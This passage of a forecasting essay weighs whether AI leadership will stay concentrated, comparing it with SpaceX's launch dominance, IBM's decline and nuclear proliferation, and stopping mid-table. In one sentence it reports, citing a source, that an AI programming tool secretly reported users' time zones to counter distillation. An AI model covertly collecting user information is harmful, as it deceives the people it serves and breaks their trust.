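Fortune (2026) reports SpaceX's claim to have launched more than 80 per cent of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023. BryceTech's world total of about 2,700 tonnes supports the claim for 2025, giving SpaceX a share of 82 per cent. McDowell's *Satellite statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages, gives a total of 3,194 tonnes, which would lower the share to 69 per cent. That is too low if McDowell includes SpaceX's Dragon capsules and the company's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), leaves them out by counting only payload "deployed to orbit". A share of 82 per cent would make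 the market equivalent to at most 1.5 equal firms by mass, whereas SpaceX's share of launches would allow up to nearly four.

About three-quarters of Falcon 9's 165 flights in 2025 carried satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Without those flights, SpaceX would have made about 40 of the world's remaining 200 launches, fewer than half as many as China.

Wall (2026) reported in *A vision of the future* that in November 2026, for the first time in four years, Falcon 9 launched no Starlink missions. The United States made 12 launches that month and China made 11. SpaceX plans to launch its next Starlink satellites on Starship, which can carry far more at once, so the low American count doesn't mean that the company is losing its lead. By McDowell's running total, the United States has launched about 85 per cent of the world's mass to orbit in 2026, the same share as in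 2025.

### How reuse and Starlink support each other

The booster, or first stage, is the most expensive part of a rocket. LandSpace, a private Chinese company, estimates that the first stage makes up about 70 per cent of the cost of building its Zhuque-3, while fuel makes up 1 to 3 per cent of launch expenses, according to Global Times' *All 9 recovered engines from China's Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*. Reuse spreads the booster's cost over many flights. But a reusable booster must save fuel for landing and usually carry legs, so the rocket can lift less.

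The results below use LandSpace's figure of 70 per cent. They also assume that recovering and servicing a reusable booster adds 5 per cent of the cost of a new rocket to every flight, and that landing reduces the payload by a quarter. The cost of a rocket that flies once is set at 100.

| Flights per booster | Cost per flight | Cost for the same payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not recovered) | 100 | 100 |
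| 2 | 70 | 93 |
| 10 | 42 | 56 |
| 25 | 38 | 50 |

Most of the saving from reusing a booster comes within its first ten flights. After that, the upper stage, which SpaceX still discards on every Falcon 9 flight, makes up most of the cost. SpaceX therefore wants to reuse both stages of Starship.

A company also needs enough launches to make reuse worthwhile. In 2018 Alain Charmeau, then head of Ariane's manufacturer, pointed out that if each rocket could fly ten times, ten launches a year would require his factory to build only one rocket a year. The factory would still have to pay for its tools and keep its skilled workers between rockets.

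SpaceX avoided this problem by becoming its own largest customer. Cheap launches let it put up thousands of its own satellites, which filled rockets that had no other buyers. It launched 98 rockets in 2023 and 170 in 2025.

Engineers also learn from frequent flights how to make reuse cheaper. LandSpace is only beginning to do so. Jiao Yamin, who heads planning at its engine base, told Global Times that the hardest decision was how much of a used engine to take apart, and that making it required data from real flights. LandSpace plans to drop unnecessary checks as it collects more data.

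SpaceX has profited from its lead in rockets mainly by selling internet service, a market where it competes with providers that don't own rockets. According to the financial results it published before selling shares, its internet business had an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. Its launch business lost $657 million that year while paying to develop Starship, and had earned only $21 million the year before.

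### The part played by NASA and the military

Public contracts supported SpaceX before it had a proven rocket. In 2006 NASA agreed to help pay for a rocket and capsule that could take cargo to the International Space Station. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to running out of money, NASA ordered 12 cargo flights for $1.6 billion. SpaceX spent about $300 million developing the rocket, Falcon 9. In 2011 NASA estimated that developing it would have cost about $4 billion with the agency's traditional methods and $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach.

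These contracts also made experiments cheap. After a booster had done its work for NASA or another customer, SpaceX could try to land it, and a crash cost the customer nothing. A rival without regular flights had to pay for its own tests.

The government remains an important customer, but it also supports SpaceX's rivals. In April 2025 the US military planned to give SpaceX 28 launches for $5.9 billion, ULA 19 for $5.4 billion and Blue Origin 7 for $2.4 billion. That is about $210 million a launch for SpaceX, $280 million for ULA and $340 million for Blue Origin, though the missions differ in difficulty, so these averages are only a rough comparison of prices. The military chose to keep three suppliers even though it could have ordered everything from SpaceX.

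### How long rivals took to land a booster

SpaceX claims in its prospectus that the 2015 landing gave it "at least a 10-year lead". The dates roughly support this.

| Organisation | First recovery of an orbital booster | First reuse |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | December 2015 | March 2017 |
| Blue Origin | November 2025 | April 2026 |
| CASC (Chinese state company) | July 2026 | planned by end of 2026 |
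| LandSpace | August 2026 | not yet by 20 November 2026 |

Blue Origin, founded by Amazon's Jeff Bezos, first landed a booster from its New Glenn rocket nearly ten years after SpaceX's first booster landing. By then SpaceX had landed boosters more than 500 times, according to *Blue Origin lands New Glenn booster for the first time* (Jacobs, 2025).

Blue Origin flew the same booster again five months later, while SpaceX had needed 15 months to reuse one. But the booster had new engines, and the rocket left its satellite in the wrong orbit, according to *Blue Origin reuses huge New Glenn rocket for 1st time*. In May 2026 a test accident damaged the launch site. Blue Origin is targeting January 2027 for the next flight (EconoTimes, *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports*, 2026).

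CASC caught its Long March 10B booster in a grid of cables above a ship, so the rocket did not need landing legs (SoylentNews 2026, reprinting Ars Technica). Billings (2026), in *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone*, points out that no other organisation had recovered a booster so smoothly on a rocket's first flight. Other Chinese rockets had failed similar tests in the months before (McCarthy 2026, *China reports reusable rocket breakthrough as it vies to catch up*).

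Rivals fell ten years behind partly because they chose to wait. In the mid-2010s, both ULA and Ariane's manufacturer designed new rockets to fly only once, because they doubted that reuse would pay at their launch rates. Companies that started later moved faster. LandSpace landed a Zhuque-3 booster on the rocket's second flight, less than three years after announcing the design. The company had the advantage of knowing that a booster could land and fly again. But no rival has yet shown that it can reuse boosters as often or as cheaply as SpaceX.

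### Why governments pay for their own rockets

A country without its own rocket needs another country's permission to reach orbit. Europe was in this position after Russia withdrew its Soyuz rockets in 2022 and Ariane 5 retired in 2023. The new Ariane 6 was late, so Europe bought launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9 for some of its Galileo navigation satellites. European governments then agreed to support Ariane 6 with up to €340 million a year, although Falcon 9 was cheaper.

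Private customers can have the same problem. Amazon is building a satellite internet service to compete with Starlink, and delays to New Glenn forced it to buy some of its launches from SpaceX. A company has few alternatives to its rival's rockets if no other company can launch often enough.

China has more to gain from its own rockets because it wants to launch military satellites and an internet network, and a foreign company could refuse to carry them. Nearly 20 of its launches in 2025 carried internet satellites, according to Global Times' *China's CERES-2 rocket returns to flight, placing four satellites into orbit* (2026). Launching these satellites could give Chinese companies the steady demand that Starlink gave SpaceX. SpaceX can't win that business with low prices, because China would not give it to an American company.

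### Whether an AI lead would last as long

Knowledge spreads faster in AI than in rocketry. Researchers publish papers and change employers. A developer can also learn from a rival's product, whereas a rocket company can't learn to land a booster by buying a launch. In a method called distillation, the developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic was worried enough about Chinese developers doing this that its programming tool secretly reported users' time zones, according to *The Warring States Period*.

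A developer with an AI system that greatly speeds up research might not sell it. SpaceX earned more from using its rockets for Starlink than from selling launches, and an AI developer could similarly gain most by using its best model to build the next one. Rivals could not then train their own models on its outputs. They would have to rely on papers, staff who leave the leading developer and their own discoveries, and the leader would have good reason to stop publishing.

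AI developers are also unlikely to repeat the mistake of the rocket makers whose years of doubt and waiting gave SpaceX part of its head start. Anthropic and its main rivals are already trying to use AI to build better AI, so a leader would gain little from rivals' hesitation.

Followers in AI also have the advantage of ample demand. The launch market was too small to keep several reusable rockets busy, and SpaceX created much of the additional demand itself. In AI, a developer somewhat behind the leader can still find customers and use the revenue to fund its next model, as long as the leader's prices don't fall too far. The comparison with SpaceX becomes stronger if the leader needs few customers because it could use almost unlimited amounts of AI research itself. But its chip supply would then limit its progress, and a follower with more chips might catch up.

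### SpaceX's own AI business

SpaceX became an AI developer on 2 February 2026, when it acquired xAI. The AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, more than the operating profit of SpaceX's satellite internet business. SpaceX's success with rockets has helped pay for its AI models but has not put them ahead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

SpaceX argues in its prospectus that owning its computers lets it train models faster and more cheaply, and so improve them sooner. This is similar to the argument for its lead in rockets. But in its summary of each business's main challenges, the prospectus lists well-funded new competitors for AI, while for rockets it lists only the difficulty of developing Starship.

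SpaceX's agreement to rent computers to Anthropic runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. SpaceX currently builds its data centres on the ground, as its rivals do, but hopes to start putting AI computers into orbit as early as 2028. If orbital computers proved cheaper to run than data centres on the ground, other developers might need SpaceX's rockets to keep up, and its lead in launch could become a lead in AI.

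## The view that today's leaders will be displaced, as IBM was by new kinds of computer

IBM dominated computing for about 25 years after 1964 with the mainframe, a large central computer that a whole organisation shares. Its dominance ended when customers moved more of their work to smaller computers, which other companies had first made for other users. Some people expect the leading AI developers to lose their position in a similar way. They think the same companies stay in front only while one technical approach lasts, and that today's leaders are therefore a poor guide to who will lead later.

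The economist Joseph Schumpeter called such upheavals creative destruction. The Next Platform's *Only A Few AI Platforms Can Survive* applies the idea to AI hardware, arguing that "Platforms always get undercut by newer, cheaper platforms" and that Nvidia's huge profits invite rivals to undercut it, as IBM's did. The article still expects only a few suppliers to survive, so displacing today's leaders may not much change how many there are.

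### LeCun's alternative to language models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never reach human-level intelligence. In an April 2026 lecture, he said the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the opposite assumption, which he called "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He had left Meta in November 2025, after twelve years building its AI research, to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion four months later (The Next Web, 2026).

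LeCun argues that a language model only predicts the next word and doesn't represent the facts behind it, according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. It also works within a fixed window of text and doesn't learn from new experience. AMI is trying to build world models, which predict what will happen after an action. Before moving, a robot with a world model could compare the results of pushing a glass with those of lifting it. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* explains that LeCun's method predicts an abstract description of a scene and ignores most of the detail. The robot needs to predict that the glass will break, but not where each splinter will land.

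Other researchers have lost confidence in the present approach. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who felt he was reaching a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, said in late 2024 that the way developers build AI was about to change.

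LeCun's criticism fits older language models better than recent ones. Goldstein and Salib point out that since late 2024 developers have improved their models mainly through reinforcement learning, which goes beyond imitating text. LeCun himself accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code and will be useful in many applications. Today's leaders could prosper from those uses for years even if he is right about human-level intelligence. But they could also lose their lead while language models still work well, as IBM did while mainframes still did their job well.

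### How IBM came to dominate

Before 1964 IBM sold several lines of computer that could not run each other's programs. A customer who outgrew one machine had to rewrite its software for the next. In April 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. IBM spent about $5 billion on it over several years, mostly on factories and on machines that it rented to customers. By comparison, the company's revenue in 1964 was about $3.2 billion.

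According to *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012), every manager of an existing computer line at IBM opposed the project. But it brought in more revenue than any other computer product line for over two decades.

In 1965 IBM had about 65 per cent of the computer market and Sperry Rand had about 12 per cent. Six smaller rivals, including General Electric, RCA and Honeywell, had between 3 and 6 per cent each. These shares give an HHI of around 4,500, the same concentration as a market of 2.2 equal firms. General Electric sold its computer business in 1970 and RCA left the industry in 1971, although RCA had designed its machines to resemble IBM's System/360.

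Software made it hard for rivals to win IBM's customers. Suppose a rival's computer costs $1 million less than IBM's, but a bank would have to spend $3 million rewriting its programs to use it. The bank stays with IBM. A laboratory that has never owned a computer has no programs to rewrite, so it saves $1 million by choosing the rival.

### New computers for new users

That difference helps explain how IBM's position weakened. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, studied thirty years of the industry and concluded that the important competition was between platforms, not firms. A platform is a set of standards that lets many products and programs work together. New platforms began by serving new groups of users and only later competed for the customers of established platforms, a pattern Bresnahan and Greenstein call indirect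 entry.

The first of these new kinds of computer was the minicomputer, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold to engineers and scientists from the 1960s, when IBM was concentrating on large organisations' business systems. By the late 1970s DEC's VAX was powerful enough to attract IBM's customers. IBM replied with the 4300, a compromise between what customers wanted and what its mainframe division would accept. The 4300 cost less than a mainframe but more than a VAX and was only partly compatible with IBM's other machines, and most buyers chose something else.

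Personal computers (PCs) started even further from IBM's business. Their early buyers were hobbyists and people who played games, so IBM had no commercial reason to care about them. Around 1979, office workers began buying PCs to run word processors and the spreadsheet program VisiCalc. By then other companies had developed the machines, the software and the shops that sold them.

The damage to mainframes came much later, in the early 1990s according to Bresnahan and colleagues, when smaller systems began to take noticeable demand from large ones. They attribute more of the damage to makers of minicomputers and workstations than to PC makers. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993. This was nearly thirty years after the first successful minicomputers, so a forecaster who correctly identified the threat in 1965 could still have been wrong about the leader for decades.

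### Why IBM could not run both businesses

IBM noticed the PC and led the market for a few years. A group in Boca Raton, Florida, had studied every PC on sale, and in 1980 IBM's top managers let it act almost as a separate company. It had less than a year to produce a design, while some observers thought IBM's normal methods would take two or three years. The group bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, published technical details so others could make software and accessories, and sold the machine through shops such as Sears. By 1984 the PC division had revenue of over $4 billion, and on its own would have been the world's third-largest computer company.

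The PC's success caused conflict within IBM. Mainframe customers paid high prices for reliability, while PC buyers wanted new products quickly and accepted some failures. When the PCjr, a home computer with a much-ridiculed keyboard, sold badly in 1984, mainframe managers worried that it would damage IBM's reputation with large customers. IBM's salespeople also objected to Sears selling to companies they regarded as their own customers, because they earned no commission on those sales.

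Bresnahan and colleagues call this a diseconomy of scope, meaning that running two businesses together costs more than running them apart. The PC division could have its own engineers and shops, but it had to share IBM's reputation. In early 1985 senior managers ended the division's independence. New PCs then needed approval from across the company and arrived later than competitors' models. Compaq, for example, was the first to sell a PC with Intel's 386 processor. IBM then tried to move the industry to a new design that it controlled, partly because its mainframe managers wanted PCs to connect to large systems. Few PC buyers needed that connection yet, and the other manufacturers agreed on a design of their own.

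Under this explanation, IBM's managers could have been acting sensibly, since they were protecting a profitable business and the mainframe division was booming in 1985. An independent PC division might still have lost its lead, because rivals could buy the same Intel and Microsoft components.

### The antitrust case and separate software

The US Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolising the market for general-purpose computers. The government dropped the case in January 1982 without breaking up the company.

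The pressure of the lawsuit may have had more effect than its outcome. In June 1969 IBM announced that it would charge separately for most software and services, which it had included in the price of a computer. This "unbundling" helped independent software companies, because customers no longer got IBM's programs at no extra charge. Historians disagree about how much the lawsuit influenced the decision. The Next Platform also credits antitrust authorities with ensuring that Amdahl and Hitachi could sell mainframes that ran IBM's software.

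Antitrust policy therefore made it easier to compete in the business around the mainframe, but it didn't create the new kinds of computer. DEC was selling minicomputers before the lawsuit began. The case was still open when IBM launched its PC in 1981, and fear of regulators might have encouraged the company to rely on outside suppliers. But the PC group already had good commercial reasons to use them, since it had to move fast and wanted other companies to make products for its machine.

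### What IBM kept

IBM never lost the mainframe market to a competitor. Amdahl stopped making IBM-compatible mainframes in 2000, while IBM still sells new ones to banks, airlines and governments. Customers with decades of software had little reason to leave, but mainframes became a smaller part of computing. Someone who counted only mainframe makers would conclude that IBM was never displaced.

Some parts of computing remained concentrated after the PC arrived. Dozens of companies assembled PCs, but most of the machines used Microsoft's operating system and Intel's processors. Instead of one company supplying the whole system, a different company dominated each important component. If AI followed this pattern, a new approach might replace three leading developers with three others, or divide their work among companies that each led in one part of it.

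A forecaster can turn the view into rough odds for a particular developer. Suppose new approaches arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and a leader survives each one with probability s. Then

chance of still leading after t years = e^(−λ(1 − s)t)

If a new approach arrives every ten years on average and a leader has an even chance of surviving each one, that leader has a 78 per cent chance of still leading after five years and a 61 per cent chance after ten. These inputs are guesses, and the formula ignores the chance of losing the lead to ordinary competition. But the risk of displacement grows with time, so this view matters less for a forecast to 2030 than for one to 2040.

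### Two changes of method in AI

AI has already had one leader, Google, that invented an important method and then fell behind. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that learns which words in a passage are relevant to each other and trains efficiently on many chips at once. OpenAI used it for its GPT models and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had announced a conversational model the year before but had not made it widely available.

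Google's hesitation resembles IBM's conflict over its reputation. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the company had to be more cautious than a small start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation. Two months later, an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. OpenAI had no search engine whose reputation a chatbot could harm.

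But Google recovered, whereas IBM never did in PCs. Google merged its two main AI research groups in 2023 and is now among the three strongest developers. It still had the researchers, the money and its own AI chips, and OpenAI's success had shown that customers would tolerate mistakes. The episode is good evidence that a leader can lose first place by being slow to sell its own invention, but weaker evidence that a leader will drop out.

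The change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was much less disruptive. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Google followed with an experimental version in December and Anthropic with its own in February 2025. Goldstein and Salib describe the shift to reasoning models as a dramatic change in how AI improves, yet they name the same three companies as leaders in 2026.

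Reasoning models helped the existing leaders because developers made them by giving language models more training. The leaders could keep using their models and chips and selling to the same customers. IBM absorbed many inventions in this way, adding technology for airline booking systems and cash machine networks to its mainframes. A new method threatens leaders more when it makes what they already own less useful, or when it first succeeds with customers they have little interest in serving.

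### Whether a new approach would need the same data centres

AMI hopes to work with manufacturers, robot makers and biomedical companies, which have plenty of data that chatbots handle badly. These companies could be the neglected customers that AMI starts with, as engineers and scientists were for DEC. AMI also has less need to start with such customers than DEC did, because AI users can change models fairly easily.

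Computing power may be a bigger obstacle. AMI's first funding round would not cover one month of Anthropic's rent to SpaceX for computers. If world models improve mainly with larger training runs, AMI will need far more money, and developers that already have data centres could copy a successful method and use it at larger scale. Google DeepMind already builds world models, and Meta still has the research that LeCun's group did there, so neither would start from nothing. AMI's investors include Nvidia and Samsung, according to eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*, so even the newcomer has ties to current AI hardware suppliers.

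Early results leave open the possibility of a cheaper route. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a world model of the kind LeCun favours, on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it could pick up and move unfamiliar objects. The model had 1.2 billion weights, far fewer than leading language models have. But moving objects on a table is far from human-level intelligence, and early language models, which could do little, were also small.

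PCs threatened IBM partly because a newcomer could build one from cheap components, without IBM's factories or sales force. An AI system that learned well from little data and ran on a computer inside a robot would similarly reduce the value of large data centres. But if the next approach needs those data centres as much as language models do, the companies that own or can afford to rent them are likely to remain among the leaders.

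## The view that states will set the number, as with nuclear weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no new country has tested one since North Korea in 2006. Germany, Japan, Canada and many others have for decades had the money and skill to build them but have not done so. Some writers on AI expect governments to decide who develops the most powerful AI too, regardless of what customers and investors would have chosen. They disagree about how many developers would remain.

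### One project or several

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that a government would probably try to nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Powerful states might also steal or seize projects abroad. But officials would first have to recognise which project mattered.

Bostrom compiled a table of technology races to judge how long a leader might stay ahead. It lists when various countries obtained fission bombs, hydrogen bombs, satellites, crewed spacecraft, intercontinental missiles and missiles with several warheads. The second country usually followed the first within a few months to about five years. Bostrom thought that surveillance and global trade might shorten such lags but not eliminate them.

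The United States had a monopoly on the bomb only from 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes two ways it could have tried to keep it. It could have threatened the Soviet Union and, if necessary, attacked it, or used its advantage to form a world government with itself at the centre. In 1946 it did propose putting nuclear technology under an international body, but the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union became the second nuclear state partly because the United States was unwilling to go to war to prevent it.

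Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the United States to act sooner with AI. In *The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts a government-led AI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading developers would merge voluntarily, at least in name, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would not have to own the project. He compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

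His main reason is that he doubts any private company could stop Chinese spies from copying its model weights. He also thinks that no chief executive should control such a powerful weapon, and that competing companies would hurry past safety problems. Allied countries would join the American project. Others would share the peaceful benefits of AI if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

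This would leave one leader in the United States and its allies, and perhaps another in China. Aschenbrenner separately expects "2-3 or so leading players" because computing costs so much and developers now keep their methods secret. He expects private companies to compete in civilian uses after the dangerous early years.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has called for something similar. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), it formally recommended a "Manhattan Project", after the program that produced the first atomic bombs, to build artificial general intelligence. But in late 2026 the leading American developers were still separate companies, so Aschenbrenner's merger would have to happen quickly to meet his dates.

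In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because they think rivals would see it as a bid for dominance and respond. They expect a form of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state seemed about to gain a decisive lead, another would sabotage its project, perhaps by hacking it or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres, so each state would have reason not to seek such a lead. They also propose controls on chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and hostile states. Their strategy suggests a few great powers at a similar level, each of which could have several companies.

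*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but doubts that it could stop progress permanently. If developers protected their systems well against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

An agreement might reduce the number further. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each government would prefer that nobody raced but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would race even if it knew the other would stop. If this is right, the United States and China could both stop, provided each could check what the other was doing.

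### Sixty-one years of nuclear tests

The dates of first tests show how slowly nuclear weapons spread.

| Country | First test | Years after previous country | Years after United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| France | February 1960 | 7.4 | 14.6 |
| China | October 1964 | 4.7 | 19.3 |
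| India | May 1974 | 9.6 | 28.8 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 24.0 | 52.9 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 8.4 | 61.2 |

Israel is the ninth nuclear state. It has never acknowledged its weapons or a test, but most outside experts think it had a bomb by about 1967.

The average gap between countries' first nuclear tests was 4.8 years up to China's test and 14 years after it. Test dates exaggerate the slowdown, though. Pakistan could probably have made a bomb by the late 1980s, and South Africa had its first device in about 1979 without openly testing one. Counting Israel and South Africa, five countries acquired the bomb in the 42 years after China's test, or one every 8.4 years.

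Nine countries followed the United States in acquiring nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2006. If new nuclear states had kept appearing at random at that average rate, the chance of none in the next twenty years would have been about 5 per cent. *Forecasting nuclear proliferation* (2020) allows for a slowdown with a model in which the expected number of new nuclear states changes by a constant percentage each year. It still concludes that nuclear weapons are likely to spread further.

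The number of nuclear states can also fall. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990 as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil and Libya abandoned weapons programmes, or serious preparations for them, before they had a bomb.

A count of states hides large differences in strength, as a count of AI companies does. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine nuclear-armed countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including about 9,745 in military stockpiles. The United States and Russia held 83 per cent of those stockpiles. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for stockpiled warheads is about 3,500, equivalent to just under three equal-sized arsenals.

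### Why forecasters expected more

In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, warned President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. A month later Kennedy said publicly that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. By the end of that decade about eight countries in total had nuclear weapons, including South Africa.

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had reason to emphasise the danger, and his warning may have helped to prevent what he feared. But Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) reviewed six decades of forecasts and found that most had also expected too many nuclear states, too soon. The table compares four lists from that history with what happened.

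| Forecast | Countries named | Countries that built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 | 3 (China, France, India) |
| McNamara, 1963 | 8 | 4 (China, India, Israel, South Africa) |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966 (for 1975 to 1985) | 8 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |

The National Planning Association, an American research group, had looked at industrial and technical capacity. Early forecasters often assumed that a country able to build a bomb would want one. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation" once it was physically able to build one. He was nearly right about the few countries that had tested a bomb by then, but those were the countries that had wanted one most.

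Beaton's own forecasts show how much one event could influence opinion. In 1962 he and John Maddox assessed when ten countries could build a bomb and whether their governments wanted to. They expected India, Sweden, Israel and Canada to hold back, and were right about two of the four. After China's test Beaton became much more pessimistic, and by 1966 he thought there might be 32 nuclear states by 1995, when there were actually eight.

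Forecasters also assumed that each new nuclear state would push its neighbours to follow. India's test did encourage Pakistan, but most of the longer chain reactions that analysts imagined never started. *Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) argues that American experts and officials shared a view of nuclear history that made it hard for them to imagine new policies.

Yusuf found that the lists included every country that eventually built nuclear weapons, but forecasters couldn't tell which candidates would stop. They also predicted dates poorly, sometimes too early and sometimes too late. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

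A forecast of AI leaders that counts every country with enough money, engineers and electricity could make the same mistake. Some of those countries may prefer to buy access to another country's models, much as Canada and Japan rely on American nuclear protection.

### What held the number down

The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that explodes. Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and a uranium weapon typically needs that raised to about 90 per cent. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant to separate it from used fuel. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money producing these two materials.

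Such plants are hard to hide and easy to damage. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007. But the world is not short of fissile material. Yusuf cites a 2007 estimate that there was enough for about 117,000 bombs, 40 per cent of it in civilian stocks. Most governments that want a bomb can't get this material because its owners guard it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has added inspections since 1970. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons, while every other member promises not to get any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that those members do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In return, members can get help with nuclear power. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A later essay published by the American Academy of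 Arts & Sciences noted that an Iranian exit would be only the second in the treaty's history.

The system has gaps. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Governments later tightened inspections, and a United Nations resolution now requires all states to protect nuclear materials and control their export.

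Alliances gave many of the most capable countries less reason to want a bomb. An American intelligence estimate in 1960 concluded that European allies would not build one as long as they trusted American protection. Sweden, which appeared regularly on the early lists, stayed outside NATO but still gave up its plans. It has since joined, and a researcher told DW that its nuclear policy has changed drastically.

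The United States could also threaten to withdraw its protection. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for defence, to stop their programmes. Sanctions worked less well on countries with fewer ties to lose. They helped persuade Libya to give up its programme in 2003, but they did not stop Pakistan or North Korea.

Many governments would also have gained little from a bomb. A country without a dangerous enemy would have paid for a weapon it could hardly use, and might have frightened its neighbours into building their own. The political scientist John Mueller stresses this "limited appeal and value" in *Atomic Obsession*, and says efforts to control the spread of nuclear weapons have had only modest success.

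It is hard to tell how much each restraint contributed, because countries that did not want weapons were also the most willing to sign the treaty. Heisbourg argues in *How bad would the further spread of nuclear weapons be* that governments have never treated stopping proliferation as an overriding aim. For instance, the United States gave Pakistan large amounts of aid in the 1980s to get help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The number stayed low despite such compromises, which suggests that lack of demand mattered at least as much as enforcement.

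### How much cost explains

Cost mattered most for the first nuclear weapons programmes. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American economic output at its peak, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. Few countries could have spent that much in 1945. Later programmes cost less because the basic design was known to work, and McNamara expected production costs to fall by a factor of two to five.

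Cost also explains why the smaller nuclear powers did not try to match the American and Soviet arsenals, with their long-range missiles and submarines, but it does not explain why there are nine nuclear states. If capital cost had determined which states built nuclear weapons, the nuclear states would more closely match the world's largest economies. North Korea has nuclear weapons and Germany does not, although Germany's economy is more than a hundred times as large.

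The nuclear comparison therefore supports a forecast that politics will determine the number of AI leaders, but it gives no reason to expect nine, because that number resulted from particular wars, alliances and choices. Governments could also settle on very different numbers of leaders within one country. The United States has two main laboratories that design nuclear warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore, and it founded the second partly to compete with the first. State control of AI would therefore not necessarily mean a merger like the one Aschenbrenner expects.

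### Where AI differs from the bomb

Nuclear weapons have no private buyers, so a country that gives them up loses no sales. AI developers earn billions of dollars from ordinary customers, and a government that closed them down would end those sales and hurt the businesses that use their models. This revenue also lets companies enter the industry without state funding. Aschenbrenner points out that nuclear power and jet airliners became commercial after governments had paid for related military work. AI became commercial first, so governments would have to take control of an industry that already has many customers.

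States have been slow to set the number of frontier AI leaders. Ferguson (2026), a historian, saw two barely controlled races in June 2026, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

An agreement would also be harder to check. Instruments around the world can detect the shock from an underground nuclear explosion, but training a much better model produces no comparable signal. The developer can keep the model for its own use, and outsiders may learn what it can do only after its release. Deterrence by sabotage has the same weakness, because a government needs to know that a rival is close to a decisive lead before attacking. Without that knowledge, it could attack too late or attack a project that was not a threat.

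A state also remains a nuclear power without improving its weapons. France had only fission bombs until 1968, but they could still have destroyed a Soviet city. An AI developer that relied on an eight-year-old model would not be a leader, so a government can remove an AI leader by stopping its next generation of models. Control over AI would have to continue year after year, but it could take effect faster than control over nuclear weapons.

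### Chips as the new fissile material

Supporters of the nuclear comparison can reply that AI also depends on a scarce physical input, advanced chips, almost all of which TSMC makes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments treat these chips like fissile material, by recording where they are and preventing smuggling.

In some ways chips would be easier to control.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
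|---|---|---|
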